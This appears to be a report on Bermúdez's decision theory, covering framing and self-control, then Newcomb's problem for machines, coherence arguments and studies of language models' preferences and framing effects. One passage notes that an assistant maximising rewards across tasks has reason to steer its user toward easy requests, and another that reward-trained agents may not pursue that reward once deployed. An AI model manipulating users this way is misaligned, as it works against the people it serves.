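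Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, questions whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. If they differ in meaning or pick out different outcomes, then choosing differently under each description proves nothing about framing or human rationality. Mandel complains that Bermúdez treats this problem only parenthetically. In the disease problem, a student might read "200 saved" as *at least* 200 saved, and "400 deaths" as at least 400 deaths. The certain option is then better in the first version than in the second, so it is consistent to accept it in the first and refuse it in the second.

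Mandel's point damages the textbook case for human irrationality more than it damages Bermúdez, whose defence relies on people who know that they are facing one outcome. It partly applies to his own examples, since "murder" implies a wrong and "Artemis's will" implies a command. But Agamemnon knows about both throughout, so neither description tells him anything new. Bermúdez can give Mandel this answer, but it makes it harder to explain why the choice of description should matter to a rational agent.

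### Reframing a temptation

Bermúdez also uses framing to explain self-control. In the usual model, a person faces a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They prefer the larger one while both are far off, but may switch as the smaller one gets close. He proposes that people can resist by reframing the later reward as *having successfully resisted* the temptation.

For the drinker at the bar, staying sober was worth 6 and drinking 9. Suppose that having resisted a drink is worth 10. The temptation is real, because 9 is more than 6, but the drinker can still order water, because 10 is more than 9. Ordering water maximises their present utility, so they don't need the mysterious power to act against their preferences that resolute choice seemed to require. The preferences are quasi-cyclical, since the drinker knows that staying sober and having resisted are the same outcome.

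To explain the extra 4 points, Bermúdez mentions the perceived virtue of overcoming temptation and the signal that one will be able to resist next time. But both are features of a sober evening, so someone who accepts the invariance principle can include them in its value. Staying sober was then worth 10 all along, and the reframing reminded the drinker of something they had left out. Bermúdez could object that on this view there was never a temptation to overcome. That seems wrong, because a craving can be hard to resist even for someone who, on balance, prefers to resist it.

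Reframing seems to change behaviour. Bermúdez cites a 1975 experiment by Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker in which children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited. Children told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds and pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 for those told to think of the treats as chewy or crunchy. In a 2014 study by Eran Magen and colleagues, people were more patient when a choice between $5 today and $10 in a month also mentioned that each option paid $0 on the other date. These results support the idea that attention to different features affects self-control. They are weaker evidence for Bermúdez's particular mechanism, because the experimenters supplied the frames, and thinking of clouds made the temptation less appealing, whereas his drinker makes resistance more appealing. The results also have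 no bearing on whether the change in valuation is rational.

### Repair, or the end of invariance?

If Bermúdez's 2022 view is right, part of the conflict he described in 2009 goes away. At least in cases like the surgeon's, an assessor no longer has to insist that there is one outcome where an observer needs two. And when a drinker reframes the choice, the drinker can follow the theory at the bar, an assessor can approve of the result, and an observer can explain it by the same motive.

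It is hard to say which framing effects are rational. Bermúdez proposes that they can be rational when it is rational to have a complex and many-sided response to a complex situation. But an assessor can apply that only by already knowing which responses are rational, which is very close to the circularity he found in Broome's principle. Knowing that the descriptions are equivalent cannot be enough, or a shopper could rationally pay more for meat labelled "75% lean" than for the same meat labelled "25% fat", as long as they knew the labels were equivalent. The estranged sibling, too, can think of continued coldness as "having successfully resisted forgiving him" and so keep up the grudge with exactly the same utilities as the drinker. An assessor therefore still needs a standard from outside the utility table to tell the good reframing from the bad one.

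The theory also becomes worse at guiding choice. The drinker acts on whichever description of sobriety has the higher utility. If Agamemnon did the same, he would follow Artemis's will and disregard the fact that the sacrifice is murder, so he would not be responding to the full range of reasons. Bermúdez doesn't offer a rule that separates the two cases. For political deadlocks such as the clash between "gun control" and "gun safety", he recommends stepping back from one's own frame, imagining the other from the inside and comparing the reasons each brings out. He thinks it highly unlikely that any general algorithm will resolve every such dispute.

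So Bermúdez has given up invariance as a universal norm, though he doesn't defend every framing effect. In 2009 he argued against Schick that dropping invariance also means dropping the axioms that give expected utility theory its authority. He later answered that the agent still maximises utility, but over framed outcomes. The utilities can still be ranked, but ordering water scores 10 under one description and 6 under another, while drinking scores 9, so the drinker can maximise utility by choosing either. The theory rules out neither choice until something else rules out a frame. Bermúdez thinks it plausible that there are norms for how people construct their decision problems, and those norms would have to supply most of the constraint that invariance used to provide.

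## Designing and predicting AI agents with decision theory

Developers can partly choose how an AI agent makes decisions, whereas people have little say in how they make their own. This makes Bermúdez's three roles easier to tell apart, because the theory a developer builds into an agent need not be the one others use to assess or predict its behavior. The literature on AI agents does not seem to draw on *Decision Theory and Rationality*, so the application of the book's distinctions to AI agents is this report's own.

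### Newcomb's problem for a machine

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice an agent makes.

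| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that utility is proportional to money. One way to calculate expected utility is to use the probability of each forecast *conditional* on the choice, which measures how strongly the choice is evidence for the forecast:

$$EU(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

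$$EU(\text{both boxes}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

So the agent should take one box. This method favours one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever $p$ is. *Causal decision theory* uses probabilities like $p$, which reflect only what an act can bring about, while *evidential decision theory* uses probabilities conditional on the act. James Joyce proved a theorem in 1999 that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Newcomb's problem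 is not one of Bermúdez's three challenges, but it also calls for an addition to the core theory.

A program can be much easier to predict than a person, since anyone with a copy can run it in advance. Copies also create a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two isolated players each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the players think exactly alike, one player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate, but doesn't cause it. David Lewis concluded in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Bermúdez denied this in 2013, arguing that what an agent must know for Newcomb's problem to have its force is what prevents the problem from being a Prisoner's Dilemma. A later reply defends Lewis, arguing that neither this objection nor Bermúdez's distinction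 between choosing against a fixed situation and choosing against another chooser refutes his claim.

### Why a two-boxer might build a one-boxer

A *criterion of rightness* is a statement of what makes a decision rational, and a *decision procedure* is the method an agent uses to make decisions. By the causal criterion, a decision is rational only if no alternative has better expected effects. The obvious matching procedure is to estimate the effects of each act and choose the best. But someone who accepts the criterion may not want a machine that follows the procedure.

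Suppose a developer builds a machine on Monday, the predictor inspects it on Tuesday, and the machine chooses on Wednesday. The developer's design affects what the predictor finds. A one-boxing machine will win $990,000 on average and a two-boxing machine $11,000, and this time the difference is causal. A developer who is convinced that taking both boxes is rational should therefore still build a one-boxer. The developer can say, without contradiction, that the machine acted irrationally and that it was right to build it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel view about people, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational.

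Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code matches its own byte for byte, and otherwise refuses. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no opponent can exploit one. If we hold the other program's action fixed, each CliqueBot would do better by refusing. But a programmer whose opponent is a CliqueBot would lose its cooperation by entering a program that refuses, so a programmer who cares only about effects has good reason to enter CliqueBot too.

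This supports Buchak's case against inseparability, because here a theory assesses the machine's choice without being the procedure that guides it. It also gives some support to incompatibility, since the rule that suits the critic doesn't suit the machine. Bermúdez could reply that the causal criterion still guides the developer on Monday. But Bermúdez's guiding role concerns the agent who faces the decision, and on Wednesday that is the machine.

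Other theorists reject the split. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, and asks what the experiment should vary. If it varies the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, agents who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer than those who take one. If it varies the decision theory agents follow, and the predictor can respond, those whose theory recommends one box usually get $1,000,000 and the rest usually get $1,000. A success-first theory is one that does well in the second kind of experiment.

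Success-first theories differ from evidential decision theory, as a transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows. In this version, the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing. Evidential decision theorists then take both boxes, as causal decision theorists do, because their choice is no longer evidence about the million. An accurate predictor will have foreseen this, so both usually find the million missing. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind even in this version usually finds the million there.

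If Greene is right, the decision theory a developer should build into a machine is also the standard for judging what the machine does. This supports the part of Bermúdez's inseparability claim that ties assessment to guidance, but it counts against his claim that no version of decision theory can serve both roles. Neither point bears on whether the theory can explain choice.

Causal decision theorists usually answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so the riches of one-boxers don't show that one-boxing is rational. The transparent version makes this answer more persuasive. An agent that can see the million and still leaves the $1,000 gives up money for no further benefit, much as the drinker at the bar gives up a drink to keep to a plan made at home. Greene counts Edward McClennen, a leading defender of resolute choice, among the earlier success-first theorists. Keeping to a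 plan may be easier for a machine than for the drinker, since its developer can build in the plan without the craving. But this only explains how a machine could leave the $1,000, which causal theorists don't dispute. It doesn't show that leaving the money is rational.

Both sides would build a one-boxer for any prediction made after construction, but they disagree about earlier predictions. If the predictor filled the boxes on Sunday, after studying the developer's plans, nothing the developer does on Monday can affect the contents, so a causal theorist would want the machine to take both boxes. The machine would then have to check the date of each prediction before choosing. Critics of causal decision theory find this rule contrived, and object that the machine still earns less than a one-boxer whenever the prediction came before construction.

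### Will advanced agents maximise expected utility?

Developers can inspect a machine they have built, but people also want to predict how agents that don't exist yet will behave. The *coherence argument* is an attempt to do this using the axioms of expected utility theory. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the argument and trace its influence on research into making AI systems act on human values.

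Suppose an AI agent that rents computers prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to switch to a supplier it prefers. Starting with C, it switches to B, then to A, then back to C, and is left with its original supplier and $3 less. Its preferences violate transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Defenders of the axioms construct similar traps, called *money pumps*, for agents that violate the others. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent that satisfies all the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. The defenders conclude that sufficiently advanced agents will act this way, because otherwise others could exploit them.

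One reason to expect this, according to Levine, is that competition may weed out agents that lose money in such ways. Another is that developers train agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an agent trained on a reward often doesn't pursue that reward once deployed.

The coherence argument uses a standard of rational choice to predict how agents will behave, which seems to support Bermúdez's inseparability claim. But the link between standard and prediction depends on how much an agent loses by violating the axioms, so it could hold in a market where traders exploit every violation and fail where nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

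The main objection concerns the completeness axiom. An agent that allocates medical research funds might prefer a cancer trial with a $10,000 bonus to the same trial without it, but have no preference between either of these and a malaria trial. (If it considered the cancer and malaria trials exactly equal, it would prefer the cancer trial with the bonus to the malaria trial.) Starting with the cancer trial and the bonus, the agent could swap them for the malaria trial, then swap that for the cancer trial alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they lose it $10,000.

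Johan Gustafsson used a money pump argument in 2022 to defend completeness. Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that an agent can escape by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down, and Sami Petersen developed a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Under such a rule the agent keeps the malaria trial, because it gave up something better than the cancer trial alone. This seems to answer the money pump, but it requires the agent to let past options affect its present choice. Anyone who thinks that only present preferences and options matter, as in the case against resolute choice, will find this requirement hard to accept as a standard of rationality. It is less of a problem for prediction, since a developer can build an agent that remembers what it turned down.

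Developers might even want an agent to have incomplete preferences. An assistant that adds up its rewards across all the tasks it will ever do has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an agent that can compare any two ways of carrying out a given sequence of tasks, but has no preference between different sequences. Such an agent would try to do each task well and have no reason to manipulate which tasks it gets. They concede nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

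Another objection is that the ideal behind the coherence theorems requires a lot of computation. As Levine notes, the ideal agent updates its beliefs exactly and compares an exponentially large number of possible futures. Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that for many utility functions no agent can feasibly make choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. It can approximate the maximum and break the axioms, or obey the axioms and perhaps fall far short of the maximum. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can take substantial resources and bring only limited benefits. More computing power improves approximations, but an agent that is hard to exploit in practice may still be some way from satisfying the axioms.

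Even if the argument succeeded, it would support very few predictions by itself. A machine that does nothing maximises a utility function that ranks doing nothing highest. To predict what a machine will do, an observer also needs to know its utilities, as in the example of the walker's umbrella.

Knowing an agent's utilities makes it much easier to infer its causal model from its behaviour. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with an agent that chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure the patient. Suppose treatment A works only on one form of a disease and treatment B only on the other. An experimenter tells the agent that the patient has the first form with probability $\alpha$, and raises $\alpha$ until the agent switches from B to A. If it switches at 0.6, then 0.6 times its estimate of A's cure rate equals 0.4 times its estimate of B's, so it must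 consider A two-thirds as effective as B. The theorem extends this inference to whole causal models, for agents that perform nearly optimally across many such changes. Without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both the agent's goals and its model.

### Do a language model's choices reveal what moves it?

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of hypothetical questions and fit utilities to its answers, much as Ramsey imagined doing with people. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean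 accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model in every domain.

The next step tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations, supposedly for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the outcomes. Other comparisons checked whether anything in a prompt could change the quality of the work.

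| Difference between the two prompts | First prompt's share of wins |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. A wider gap in utility made no difference. The essays were the only task where the models could also reason first, and reasoning made no difference there either. Pleading with the models to try harder did improve their work, so they were not already doing their best.

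This fits Bermúdez's verdict, as Buchak reports it, that operational utility is of only limited use for prediction. The utilities predicted further choices of the same kind very well but were no help in predicting how well the model would write. Someone who equates preference with choice can't even say that the model failed to act on a preference, because on that view the essays are just more behaviour to fit.

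Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured preferences are not desires that motivate the models as similar preferences would motivate an animal. But the models may instead have doubted that the competition was real. Extra effort raises expected utility only if the agent thinks it could win and the sponsor will pay, so a model that thought the competition was fictional would have no reason to try harder, however much it valued the outcome. The poorer work for harmful causes shows that the models didn't ignore the stated outcomes altogether, but they could have reacted to the harmful wording without believing in the sponsor. The study did not include the latest frontier models, and agents that take real actions over days may have better grounds for believing that their work has consequences.

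### Equivalent instructions and unequal answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) supplied the payoffs and looked for beliefs, instead of measuring a model's own utilities. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, decided whether to test patients for kidney disease, whether to vote against a suspect in the party game Werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions to follow up. Each setting had 500 cases, and every model answered 16 prompts about each case.

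Some prompts expressed the same decision rule in different ways. One was an instruction to act if the probability of the event was above a third. Another treated a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Another described acting as a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the event has probability $p$, the bet's expected gain is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ is above a third. The instructions are therefore equivalent for an agent that maximises expected points.

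Weaker models treated the prompts differently, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's belief about a case also predicted its answers well across the prompts. The probability the model gave when asked had over 90% of that predictive power.

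So the invariance principle, which fails as a description of people, may come close to describing a capable model that has explicit payoffs. An assessor and an observer could use the same decision table for such an agent, and the conflict that Tversky and Kahneman found would be much smaller. Smolin and Wilder add that risk aversion could make it rational to treat a bet differently, in which case the instructions were not equivalent for every agent. The experiment also doesn't show how a model would value outcomes if nobody gave it the payoffs.

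Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, let the models value the outcomes themselves and found a much larger effect. They asked 82 models from 11 families to take part in a life-or-death vote, 20 times in each of two wordings. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%.

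The two wordings are not quite equivalent. Only the first covers an exact tie, and only the first states outright that choosing A is safe. Mandel's complaint about the disease problem applies here too, though an exact tie among all living humans is so unlikely that it can hardly account for a difference of 64.5 percentage points. A better defence of the models is that B is safer the more people choose it. A model could reasonably expect more people to choose B after reading that everyone survives if most people do. Its beliefs would then differ between the two wordings while its utilities stayed the same. The experiment did not measure what the models expected of others, so it shows that wording greatly affects their choices but not that they violated the invariance principle.

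Reasoning may reduce the effect. The share choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% without thinking enabled, but only from 0.3% to 25.4% with it. This was an exploratory comparison of unequal groups of responses, so differences between the models could account for some of the gap. Still, it suggests that the headline figure is a poor predictor of how newer models behave when they reason before answering.

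Framing effects may not disappear as models improve. In a 2026 working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues found that more advanced models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs but become more like humans in tasks about preferences. This could help explain why capable models did so well when the payoffs were explicit. In *Rationality as the end of thought*, a commentary on Bermúdez, Chater (2022) argues that framing effects arise even in chess and mathematics and are unavoidable for any intelligent system. Two views of a chess position may be equivalent in ways that no player can see, whereas converting a bet into a probability threshold takes one line of algebra. Bini and colleagues also found that prompting models to decide rationally reduces their biases, so a developer who wants an agent to obey the invariance principle may do better to specify the payoffs and the rule than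 to wait for a more capable model.
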